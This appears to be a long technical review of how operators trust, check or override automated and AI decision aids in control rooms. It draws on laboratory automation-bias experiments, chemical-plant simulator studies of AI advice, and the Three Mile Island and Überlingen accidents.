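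The students chose to shut down about two-thirds of the time, whichever source had called for it, so they showed no general preference for the computer. Their preference for shutting down was stronger when a real fault could release radioactivity. Skitka calls this a bias towards action, but it is also roughly what the threshold rule recommends when a real fault would be much worse than a needless shutdown. She concluded from the paper studies that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. But students reading a scenario at their own pace have nothing else to attend to, and later experiments that recorded what people looked at complicate her conclusion.

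### Looking without seeing

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system could fail in nine ways, each with its own pattern of tank levels and flows. When an alarm came on, the student had to find the cause and order the right repair, while also recording the carbon dioxide level every minute and responding to a communications check. A clock counted the seconds since the fault began, and the oxygen could drift out of range while the student worked, though there was no fixed deadline.

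One group of 14 students worked without help. A second group received a diagnosis from an automated aid, and a third received a diagnosis with a list of actions. For the fourth group, the aid also carried out the actions once the student approved them. Each aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, then got one wrong. The researchers had warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

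Without an aid, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed that fault correctly. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis: six who had received only a diagnosis, seven who had also received a list of actions, and five whose aid carried out the actions itself. The amount of automation made no significant difference, although only a large difference could have been detected in groups this small. Earlier experiments had found a difference. In a 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues review, pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft did worse with an inaccurate aid than with none, and the harm was greater if the aid recommended a response as well as diagnosing the problem.

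The most automated aid did change the students' behaviour in other ways. Students who used it accepted its diagnoses after about 21 seconds, compared with 28 for the other two groups. To confirm the most complex faults, they had to try a control action and watch what happened, but they tended to skip this step. In the final session, without the aids, these students were slightly worse at stabilising the capsule by hand than they had been at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. This loss of skill would matter in an emergency that also disabled the monitor.

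The computer logs showed that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when a reading didn't fit, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual.

A second experiment tested 88 students with only the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of them had not checked every necessary reading. Four had checked them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three of these said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

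Skitka was therefore right that people seldom knowingly reject contrary evidence. But getting them to look at it isn't enough. An operator who has just read "failing gauge" on the screen might glance at the second gauge on the cooling loop, expecting it to be normal, and miss that it has fallen too. Saying the number aloud, or writing it down before reading the monitor's diagnosis, might help, though neither experiment tested this.

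The rate at which people make this mistake varies widely, even within one laboratory task. It was 43% in the first experiment and, in the second, 20% among students who hadn't seen the aid fail before. In two earlier studies using much the same task, it was 21% and 75%. None of these figures can therefore serve as an estimate for a control room.

### When few warnings are true

Researchers use compliance to mean acting when a system gives a warning, and reliance to mean not acting while it is silent. Skitka's students complied too much when they followed wrong instructions and relied too much when they missed events the system did not announce. Operators who have heard hundreds of false alarms are more likely to comply too little.

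In four experiments published in 2014, Manzey and colleagues measured both kinds of behaviour in 256 students. They used the same simulated chemical plant as Wiczorek and colleagues, where participants had five seconds to deal with each container. The alarm detected 80% of the bad containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of true warnings from 10% to 90% by changing how many containers were bad. They let the students practise with feedback, then told them exactly how often the alarm would be right.

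In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check a warning. When 70% or 90% of warnings were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them. When half or fewer were true, 16 of the other 35 students ignored at least 90% of warnings, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. When only 10% were true, students responded to an average of 16% of warnings by the second half of the experiment. This loss of response after many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect.

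When nothing separates true warnings from false ones, either responding to every warning or ignoring them all will work at least as well as responding to some, even though responding to some may feel like a prudent compromise. When 30% of warnings were true, the students who mixed their responses acted on 47% of them. Someone who acted on 47% at random would be right about 51% of the time, while someone who ignored every warning would be right 70% of the time. By the threshold rule, someone for whom a miss does much more harm than a needless response should respond to every warning. Manzey and colleagues therefore recommend binding orders to respond to all alarms for operators who can't check them and for whom a miss would be very serious.

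In the second experiment, 80 other students could check a container by opening an image that always showed its true temperature. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their other task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of warnings were true, students checked most of them, and none ignored 90% or more. When 90% of warnings were true, students most often obeyed without checking.

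As a result, they made more correct decisions about the least reliable warnings than about the most reliable. They were right 98% of the time when 10% of warnings were true and 87% of the time when 90% were true. Both cases were equally uncertain, since a student who always guessed the likelier answer would be wrong one time in ten, and the penalties for a miss and a needless response were the same. The students apparently worried more about missing a bad container than about reworking a good one, much as Skitka's students preferred to shut down the reactor.

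Checking this often reduced the students' output in their other task. When half or fewer of the warnings were true, students who could check completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 for the students in the first experiment who couldn't. The result is still encouraging for control rooms, because it suggests that a quick independent indication can keep people responding to an alarm system that is usually wrong. It applies less well to a gauge several minutes' walk away, or to one that may itself be faulty.

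### What misses do to reliance

The same experiments also tested how students responded when the system raised no alarm and showed a green light for a container it classified as good. When they could check, students checked almost none of the green lights if 98% were correct, but about 40% if 93% were correct. A few more misses therefore made them rely on the system much less. However, the students had practised with feedback on every miss and then seen the exact figures. Operators may not find out about a miss for years, or ever if nothing serious follows.

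On the whole, false alarms reduced compliance and misses reduced reliance. In the first experiment, students in the groups with the most false alarms continued to trust the green light. Students began to intervene despite a green light only when misses became more common. In the worst case, where the green light was right just 41% of the time, two of the ten students treated nearly all green lights as alarms. The two effects may not be fully separate, since other experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite found that false alarms also reduced reliance.

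False alarms can lead a control room crew to stop complying with warnings, so it may respond to a true leak warning late or not at all. After misses, a crew may stop relying on the monitor and keep going back to the gauges, which protects it against another miss but takes attention from everything else. Since a lower alarm threshold produces more false alarms and fewer misses, designers have to decide which problem to accept.

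Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested this choice with student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display on which a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An alert warned them of aircraft that would pass too close, and it was right 75% of the time. In the first experiment, with 12 pilots, each set of 80 aircraft included ten false alarms and ten misses. In the second, a lower alert threshold produced 16 false alarms and four misses.

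The pilots complied less with the alarm when it gave more false alarms, but they detected conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. This seems to conflict with the follow-up experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which people missed fewer faults when the alarm had a higher threshold and sounded less often.

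The most likely explanation is that the pilots could look at the traffic themselves, while Wiczorek's students had only the alarm. The change in threshold was also mild, lowering the share of true warnings from 78% to 72% and raising the share of silences that were correct from 71% to 82%. On the cooling loop, where only 9% of warnings are true, a lower threshold could reduce compliance much more. The pilots' results also come from comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one.

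### Time pressure

Many of the students in the life-support experiments followed a wrong diagnosis even though they had no deadline, so automation bias can occur without time pressure. Time pressure could still change how people respond to a machine, by making them follow it more, check it less or ignore it.

The third and fourth of the 2014 alarm experiments, each with 60 students, come closest to an answer. In the third, a check required a second reading and took about 14 seconds instead of eight. In the fourth, a check again took about eight seconds, but students also had to open and close valves in sequence to replace the plant's coolant. The table gives the most common response to a warning in each experiment.

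| Experiment | 10% of warnings true | 70% true | 90% true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No way to check | Ignored | Obeyed | Obeyed |
| Check takes 8 seconds | Checked | Checked | Obeyed |
| Check takes 14 seconds | Checked | Checked | Obeyed |
| Check takes 8 seconds, extra task | Ignored | Obeyed | Obeyed |

Students checked a little less when the check was slower and much less when they had another task. They still checked most often when 30% or 50% of warnings were true, but they mostly obeyed the warnings when 70% or 90% were true and mostly ignored them when only 10% were. They also checked less when the system gave no warning. When 93% of green lights were correct, they checked only about 9% of them, down from 40%.

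Busy people check less, and whether they then follow the machine or ignore it depends on how often it has been right. If only 9% of a leak monitor's warnings are true, a hurried crew is more likely to dismiss a real leak than to shut down for a false warning. If a diagnostic aid has been right 18 times in a row, the greater danger is that the crew will accept its nineteenth answer when it is wrong. Training that only tells operators to be more sceptical would help with the aid but could make the leak monitor less effective.

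However, extra work isn't quite the same as a shorter deadline. All four experiments used a five-second limit, so they can't show what people would do with three seconds or thirty. A better test would change only the time allowed.

The first traffic experiment also had an easy and a hard version of the flying task. The hard version made pilots slower to respond to conflicts. Graded alerts, which had a separate level for borderline cases, sped up responses in the easy version but slowed them in the hard one. Over both experiments, graded alerts were no better than simple ones. The advantage that Wiczorek and colleagues found for grading may therefore shrink when operators are busiest.

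Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others that used a version of the life-support simulation. One group had an aid that would act by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a fixed time. Participants with this aid spent longer checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended actions, perhaps because they had no reason to hurry, since a quick approval would not have started the repair any sooner. They also coped better when the aid failed completely. These results support the timed veto that Inagaki modelled, but only tentatively, because the two groups worked under different time pressure and practice effects were strong.

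### From students to operators

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found both automation bias and complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine, in experts as well as novices. They explain both mainly by attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, and practice alone doesn't prevent this.

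The pilots in the icing experiment fit that account. So does a 2007 simulator study, cited by Manzey and colleagues, in which airline pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display and still got the mode wrong. Skitka reports that automation bias also persisted in a companion study of two-pilot crews. Expertise may still help somewhat. In a 2008 study, expert pilots gave more attention than novices to signs of a failure when there was one, and pilots who gave those signs more attention made more accurate decisions.

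Attention may also explain an apparent conflict with more recent work on AI. In the 2025 exam-marking study by Faas and colleagues, reviewers often tried to check every answer, whereas Skitka's students skipped much of their checking. The reviewers had no other task, but the students were also trying to fly, which is more like working in a control room during an emergency. With only 12 reviewers, the 2025 study is useful for design ideas but too small to show how often people catch an AI's mistakes.

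The mistakes of an AI monitor that learns from data could also be harder to spot than those of the aids in the older experiments. Those aids followed a script, and their designers guaranteed that the other instruments were right, so anyone who read those instruments carefully could find the mistake. A learned monitor may be wrong because a gauge is wrong, and then checking that gauge won't reveal the mistake. Checking would probably be less effective with such a monitor than it was in the experiments.

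Failures were also far more common than in a real plant. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent in 12 of 100 events, and the life-support aid was wrong after 18 correct diagnoses. A crew may work with a good monitor for years before it fails. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress effects that normally develop over months or years into a few hours, and suspect that the real loss of manual skill may be greater. The effect of real danger is harder to guess. The students in the alarm experiments could lose points worth a little money, while fear of an explosion might make people check more carefully or not check at all.

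### Practising with a system that fails

Telling people to check the aid is the simplest remedy, but it works poorly. The life-support students were explicitly told to check every diagnosis, yet 43% of those with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. In Skitka's experiment on crews, students told they must verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by students told only that they could verify them. A third group, taught what automation bias is and how to guard against it, followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

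Experiencing a failure had a larger effect. In the second life-support experiment, half of the 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the main session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier failure followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The number of correct diagnoses in between, five or twenty, made no significant difference.

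The early failure affected how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses for longer than it affected their stated trust in the aid. Their trust dropped sharply, then recovered over the next 15 to 20 correct diagnoses, although it stayed below that of students who had seen no failure. They looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm each correct diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. They didn't take significantly longer to do so, which matters when time is short.

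Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in 2010 that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. The later experiment suggests that this is too pessimistic if training includes an actual failure and not just a warning about one. But the comparison rests on only 11 mistakes, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger. The two failures also came on the same day, at most a few hours apart. An operator who sees the monitor fail in a simulator in January may have stopped checking it by June, and none of these experiments retested participants at a later date.

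Both failures in that experiment were wrong diagnoses, so it can't show whether seeing a wrong diagnosis would help people notice a fault that the aid doesn't report. Skitka's training reduced one kind of mistake without affecting the other, which is a reason to train for both. Drills for the cooling loop could include one in which the monitor misreports a real leak as a faulty gauge and another in which it raises no alarm while the pressure falls.

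## Simulated emergencies with and without AI support

In most experiments on automation bias, participants lost points for a wrong decision. In a plant simulator, a wrong decision can let the pressure fall further and set off more alarms, so researchers can measure what happens to the plant as well as what people decide. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator to compare four kinds of operator support, one of which included AI advice.

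### Four groups and three faults

The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, and has 80 alarms. Most of the 92 volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and their mean age was 25. Amazu and colleagues divided the volunteers into four groups of 23 and analysed the results of 87 people, 21 to 23 from each group.

The first group had a list of alarms, all in white, and a paper booklet of procedures. The second had the same booklet, but its alarms were ranked by colour, with red for high priority, orange for medium and yellow for low. The third group had ranked alarms and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth had the same setup as the third, plus the AI's advice. The researchers compared each group with the one before it, which isolates the effect of each change. They did not compare the AI group directly with the group that had plain alarms.

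All participants faced the same three faults, from easiest to hardest. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that training took 30 to 45 minutes and each test took 15 to 18 minutes.

In the first fault, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. The pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops unless the participant adjusts the flow of nitrogen into the tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup that starts slowly and turn down the pump in the meantime.

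The third fault causes an alarm flood. A temperature control fails in the section that recovers heat from the reactor's product, and the manual control for the cooling water doesn't work either. The participant is supposed to call a supervisor, who explains that only a field operator can make the repair. The participant has to keep the reactor from overheating until the test ends at 18 minutes.

### What the AI advised

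Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe an AI with two parts. The first is an influence diagram, a map of causes and effects that engineers built from the physics of the plant. It uses the current readings to estimate the probability of each explanation, then scores each possible action under each explanation. The software multiplies each score by the probability of that explanation, adds up the results for each action and recommends the action with the highest total.

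In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that the tank's pressure control has failed and a 20% chance of a temporary dip. Switching to manual control scores 10 if the control has failed and −2 if it hasn't, for an expected score of 7.6. Waiting scores −20 and 0, for an expected score of −16, so the software recommends manual control. This method extends the threshold rule for shutting down to any number of explanations and actions.

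The second part works out the exact setting using reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and learns from a score it receives after each. In the version Abbas and colleagues describe, the score falls as the readings move further from their targets. There are several such programs, each specialised in one kind of abnormal event, and the influence diagram activates the one that matches the event.

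A participant in the fourth group therefore saw an early warning of the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps for the current situation. The participant could press a button to accept the suggestion but did not have to follow it, and the full procedures were still on the screen.

The engineers tested this adviser on the same simulated plant they built it for. A real plant would differ from any simulation of it, so the AI's advice was probably better in these tests than it would be in a real plant.

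### Faster recovery, except in the flood

The table compares the group that had AI advice with the group that had the same alarms and procedures but no AI advice. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch to manual control | Shorter | Shorter | – |
| Time to recover the pressure | Shorter | Shorter | Does not apply |
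| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | – |
| Accuracy of the final setting | – | Better | – |
| Severity of the outcome | – | Better | – |
| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer | – | More |
| Error rate | – | – | – |

In the two simpler faults, people with AI advice acted sooner and recovered the pressure sooner. The paper also reports better "overall performance" for them, but it based that rating on recovery time, so it is not a separate finding. The error rate, the proportion of people who failed to bring the fault under control, did not change. The first fault left almost no room for improvement, since a statistical model fitted to the results put the chance of success at 98% or 99% in every group.

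Speed is still useful, because an operator who understands a fault on the cooling loop two minutes earlier has two more minutes to read the independent gauge. In the second fault, the quicker response also led to milder outcomes, on a scale from a safe tank to air entering the tank, then a shutdown, and finally an implosion.

In the flood, people with AI advice acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018), but no other measure changed significantly. Ranking the alarms had helped more. People with ranked alarms had a lower error rate in the flood than people with plain ones (p = 0.034), and they went longer before the temperature rose sharply (p = 0.002). However, their cooling settings were further from the recommended value. That measure is hard to trust because the researchers replaced six missing accuracy values with zeros, which count as perfect scores.

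### How much the comparison can bear

Amazu and colleagues ran 96 significance tests on these comparisons. If none of the support had made a difference, about five tests would have had p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. Instead, 25 did, so some of the effects are almost certainly real, but it is hard to know which.

A strict correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a limit of about 0.0005. Eight results pass, all for AI advice in the two simpler faults, and most of them concern the time people took. The benefit of ranked alarms in the flood does not pass, and it would not pass even if the correction covered only the three comparisons of error rates in the flood, which would raise the limit to about 0.017. The benefit is plausible, since people who can see which alarm matters should do better, but the finding needs to be replicated.

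The finding that AI did not help in the flood is no more certain. With 21 people in each group, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. If 7 people in one group had kept the reactor from overheating, about 14 in the other would have had to do so to reach significance. The AI may have helped somewhat, or done some harm, without producing a significant difference.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the results, and the models differ on which support was best. The table gives each model's estimate of the chance of success in the flood.

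| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The paper uses the first column to suggest that paper procedures may work better than screens or AI in a complex emergency, but the direct comparison of error rates between paper and on-screen procedures found no significant difference (p = 0.555). The model in the second column has a single coefficient for "group", which suggests that it treated the four kinds of support as steps on one scale. Such a model can't easily show that the second step was the best. Neither column is a good reason to choose or reject an AI adviser.

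It is also unclear whether the flood of alarms made the AI's advice less effective. Only one of the three faults caused such a flood, and that fault also affected a different part of the plant, came last, and could not be repaired from the control room. Any of these differences could explain why the advice worked well for a tank but made little difference when a reactor overheated.

### Why people set the advice aside

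*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that observers of the tests saw several people fail to notice the AI's suggestion at first. Some skipped a crucial step in it and failed to solve the problem. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full.

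Others tried to follow both the procedure and the AI's list. The list was a shortened version of the procedure, so the two sometimes appeared to conflict, and people who noticed this tended to stop using the AI. They overrode it because of a mismatch in wording or layout, which had little to do with the state of the plant. A monitor on the cooling loop could reduce this problem by naming the procedure step that each suggestion comes from.

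Participants also found it hard to tell whether their actions were working. Some concluded that the recommended steps had failed and switched to other procedures, sometimes the wrong ones. A process may take minutes to respond to a valve adjustment, and the written procedures did not always give a waiting time. If the AI's advice had included when to expect a change and how large it should be, participants would have had better grounds for deciding whether to keep following it.

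During the flood, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but all of them kept attending to other alarms. Since an instruction from someone with authority failed, a machine's recommendation to ignore those alarms may work no better. This supports removing or muting less important alarms before they reach the operator, despite the risk that a filter will hide a clue.

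One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window on the screen, because both buttons were blue. The designers had already changed the colour of the shutdown button once to prevent such mistakes. The control that overrides an AI monitor needs to look different from other controls and be placed away from them.

Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators ask for the AI's suggestions only if they can't solve the problem themselves, rather than seeing them straight away. That might keep operators thinking, but it could also lose the early start that produced the AI's clearest benefits. The experiment did not compare the two arrangements.

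The evidence on whether the AI helped people understand the plant is contradictory. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that the adviser improved performance and reduced workload, but warned that situational awareness may fall as people come to rely on it. Abbas and colleagues, from the same team, used the same kind of simulated plant and reported that awareness increased. The way the team measured awareness is one difficulty. Observers questioned participants during each test, but they asked the AI group about the AI's suggestion as well as the plant, and first questioned that group as early as the second minute instead of around the sixth. Some participants also found the questions intrusive when short of time.

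### Predicting which operators will fail

Software could also monitor the operator instead of the plant. Amazu and colleagues used counts of alarms, screens opened and response times from the simulator's logs to predict whether each test would end in failure. Their better model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with about 72% for always predicting success on the same tests. It missed about 22% of the failures.

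The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, but this partly measures the failure, because an overheating reactor sets off more of them. The model also used totals for the whole test, whereas a useful warning would have to come from the first few minutes, while a colleague could still step in. The researchers say their models don't yet follow events as they develop.

### Working operators at an ethylene plant

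Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) describes a smaller experiment with 11 control room operators from an ethylene plant in Canada, who had an average of about seven years' experience. They used a detailed simulation of their own part of the process.

Each test began when a large refrigeration compressor stopped. The operator had to isolate the plant by closing valves, stopping pumps and burning off excess gas in a flare. One valve stayed open when the operator tried to close it, but the screen showed it as shut. The operator had to discover this while carrying out the other steps.

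The researchers varied two kinds of support. An alarm system that adjusted to the state of the plant cut the number of alarms from about 250 to about five. A program called "safe park" carried out most of the isolation itself and reduced the operator's actions from about 120 to eight. Every operator worked with all four combinations, in random order and with a different faulty valve each time. Comparing each operator's results across the combinations removes differences in skill between operators, which helps make up for the small number of participants.

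Both kinds of support reduced operators' reported workload, but only the automation reduced the amount of gas burned before the operator found the faulty valve. Cutting the alarms from 250 to five made little difference to the amount burned, although some operators called the change a "no brainer".

This seems to conflict with the lower error rate that ranked alarms produced in the formaldehyde plant. But the operators in Canada knew their plant and its emergency procedure well, so they may have depended less on alarms to decide what to do. The students had less than an hour of training, and a red alarm may have been their best clue. The studies also measured different outcomes. The amount of gas burned depends both on how quickly the plant releases it and on how long the operator takes to find the valve, so it measures detection only indirectly.

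The safe park program follows steps that engineers wrote in advance and is not an AI monitor. The site had used it for about 20 years, long enough for operators to know what it would do. They would not have that experience with a new system that learns from data. The experiment still supports giving routine work to automation once the plant is on its way to the safe state, so that the operator has time to look for whatever the automation has missed.

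### Reactor crews and language-model assistants

Tests of aids for nuclear operators have often used students too. Abbas and colleagues summarise an experiment in which 32 graduate students used software that helped them find the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the experiment did not measure how well the students understood the situation. In scenario tests, a more recent system for the first minutes of a reactor emergency reduced the number of tasks by 95%. This would free much time, but the tests don't show that a crew would notice if the software did one of the tasks it took over wrongly.

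Both of these aids followed fixed rules. The three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson remain better evidence about licensed crews, who benefited from displays about individual components but not from displays about whole procedures. In the formaldehyde experiment by Amazu and colleagues, AI advice similarly helped with the contained faults but not clearly with the complex one. However, Amazu and colleagues compared people with and without advice, while Skraaning and Jamieson tested how automation reports its work.

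Researchers at Halden, a centre for control room studies in Norway, have also begun to simulate cyberattacks. An exploratory Halden study in the American Nuclear Society's conference proceedings, *14th Nuclear Plant Instrumentation and Control & Human-Machine Interface Technology* (2025), examined when crews would keep a plant running during an attack. Falsified readings pose a similar problem, since operators must decide whether to believe any of their screens.

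The same volume includes a paper from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute on a language-model system to support plant operators. It was one of five papers in a session on human factors and AI. Two of the others evaluated tools for predictive maintenance, where people have more time to check the software's advice.

Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *NuHF-Claw*, propose an assistant that would also assess the risk of its own advice. One part of the software matches emergency procedures to the controls on the screen. A second simulates the operator's thinking to predict how long a step will take and where the operator might become confused. A third uses a language model to help estimate the probability of human error. If the combined risk passes a set limit, the software restricts its own actions and requires a person's approval.

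This design is more cautious than a chatbot that answers every question. Xiao and colleagues tried it on a reactor simulator and report that it could predict overload and hold back unsafe recommendations. These claims are about the software and depend on how closely a simulated operator resembles a real one. Requiring approval is also a weak safeguard if the person who gives it is overloaded, which is when the limit is most likely to apply. To show that such an assistant makes a plant safer, researchers would need to give real crews the same emergencies with and without it, include some in which its advice is wrong, and compare what happens to the plant.

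### What a simulator adds and what it lacks

In a simulator, unlike in a test on recorded data, the readings change when a participant opens a valve, and a late or mistaken action makes the next decision harder. Participants also have to find and follow the right procedure while the alarms continue, and deal with other people, although researchers or trainers played those parts in both chemical plant experiments. In the ethylene experiment, the trainer followed a script so that the simulated field operator acted at the same time in every run. This makes the comparison fairer, but it removes the delays and misunderstandings of a real crew.

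Surprise is much harder to reproduce. The ethylene operators knew beforehand that the compressor would stop and a valve would then fail, so they were looking for a fault they might have missed on an ordinary shift. In the first two formaldehyde tests, the fault began one minute after the start. On a real cooling loop, the pressure might begin to fall at four in the morning after months without a fault, and the crew would first have to accept that something was wrong.

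The formaldehyde participants had been introduced to the adviser only an hour or so earlier, so they had not experienced the months of silence or false alarms that could lead them to trust or doubt it. A simulator also cannot reproduce fear, or the reluctance to order a shutdown that will lose the company a day's production. A needless shutdown in a simulator has no real consequences, so people may be more willing to move to the safe state there than at work.

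Plants could reduce some of these gaps by using the simulator training operators already have to attend. An instructor could run a long, uneventful session and introduce an unannounced fault near the end. The operators would still know they were in a simulator, though, and would probably expect something to go wrong.

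## Real emergencies in which people overrode or obeyed the machine

In a real emergency, nobody has told the crew that a fault is coming, and a wrong decision can kill people. These five cases, from 1979 to 2019, show how people decided whether to trust a machine in those conditions. None of the machines was an AI monitor that had learned from data. They all followed fixed rules, so engineers could work out afterwards why each had behaved as it did, which may be harder with a learned monitor. But the people were in much the same position as an operator with an AI monitor, because they had partial information and limited time, and the machine's output conflicted with something else they believed.

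### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The plant responded normally at first. Within eight seconds the turbine had shut down, a relief valve on the pressurizer had opened to let off pressure, and control rods had dropped into the reactor and stopped the nuclear reaction. The valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

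Two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started two emergency pumps, which added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, and his instructors had taught him not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard to control. The level gauge was probably right, but the pressurizer could be full even when the reactor wasn't. Within about another minute, steam was forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising while the reactor lost water.

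The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps at full flow, even with the valve stuck open. The plant lost about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute, roughly a third of what the pumps could supply.

The operators had nearly two hours between cutting back the pumps and the first signs of damaged fuel, at about 6:00. There were many clues in that time:

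- The pressure was falling while the level rose, a combination that the plant's superintendent of technical support had never seen.
- The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, although one procedure treated 200°F as a sign that the valve was open.
- At 4:11 an alarm warned of water collecting at the bottom of the containment building.
- Shortly after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake violently, because they were pumping steam as well as water.

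The crew explained some of these clues separately and missed the meaning of others. The drain pipe had run hot for some time because of a small leak, and the shift supervisor attributed the extra heat to the valve's brief opening. The operators switched off the shaking pumps to protect them, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core. About 100 alarms had gone off within minutes, and one operator later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel".

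Someone finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. By then more staff had arrived, and an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked by telephone whether that valve was shut. Witnesses disagreed about who suggested closing it.

The Atomic Insights blog post *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* defends the operators on the grounds that the plant had gone beyond what its designers understood. The commission's findings partly support this. The commission described the operators as conditioned to maintain a certain level in the pressurizer, and criticised the regulator for concentrating on large leaks. But a rule against cutting back emergency cooling while the pressure was still falling would have been enough to protect the core, even if the operators hadn't identified the leak.

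### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders and doesn't depend on ground radar. At that height, TCAS instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend when the aircraft are about 35 seconds from their closest approach.

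BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs what happened in the two cockpits.

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | | The controller in Zurich starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they do | TCAS instructs the crew to climb, just as the pilot begins to descend |
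| 33 | | The copilot points out the instruction to climb. The captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster | |
| 13 | The crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear | Nobody reacts to the radio report |
| 8 | | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster, and the copilot points this out |

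The aircraft had each descended about 1,100 feet when they collided. All 71 people died.

The Tupolev's captain had several possible reasons to follow the controller. The BFU suggests that he expected air traffic control to be reliable, had doubts about TCAS, and may not have known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The controller also spoke first, and the BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not already told them to descend. When the controller repeated the instruction, he seemed to confirm it, but he was relying on the same incomplete information.

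He was the only controller in the room, covering two workstations, and had been trying to telephone another airport about a late arrival. He didn't know what instructions TCAS had given either crew, because nobody had yet activated the automatic link that could have sent them to the ground. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone him, but could not get through.

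The Tupolev's crew saw the other aircraft, but it was dark, and the navigator thought the aircraft would pass beneath them. The controller had also told them that it was on their right when it was on their left.

The pilots' manuals were contradictory. One paragraph prohibited flying against a TCAS instruction, while another described air traffic control as the basic means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an aid if the crew had no contact with a controller. The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had not practised following its instructions in a simulator.

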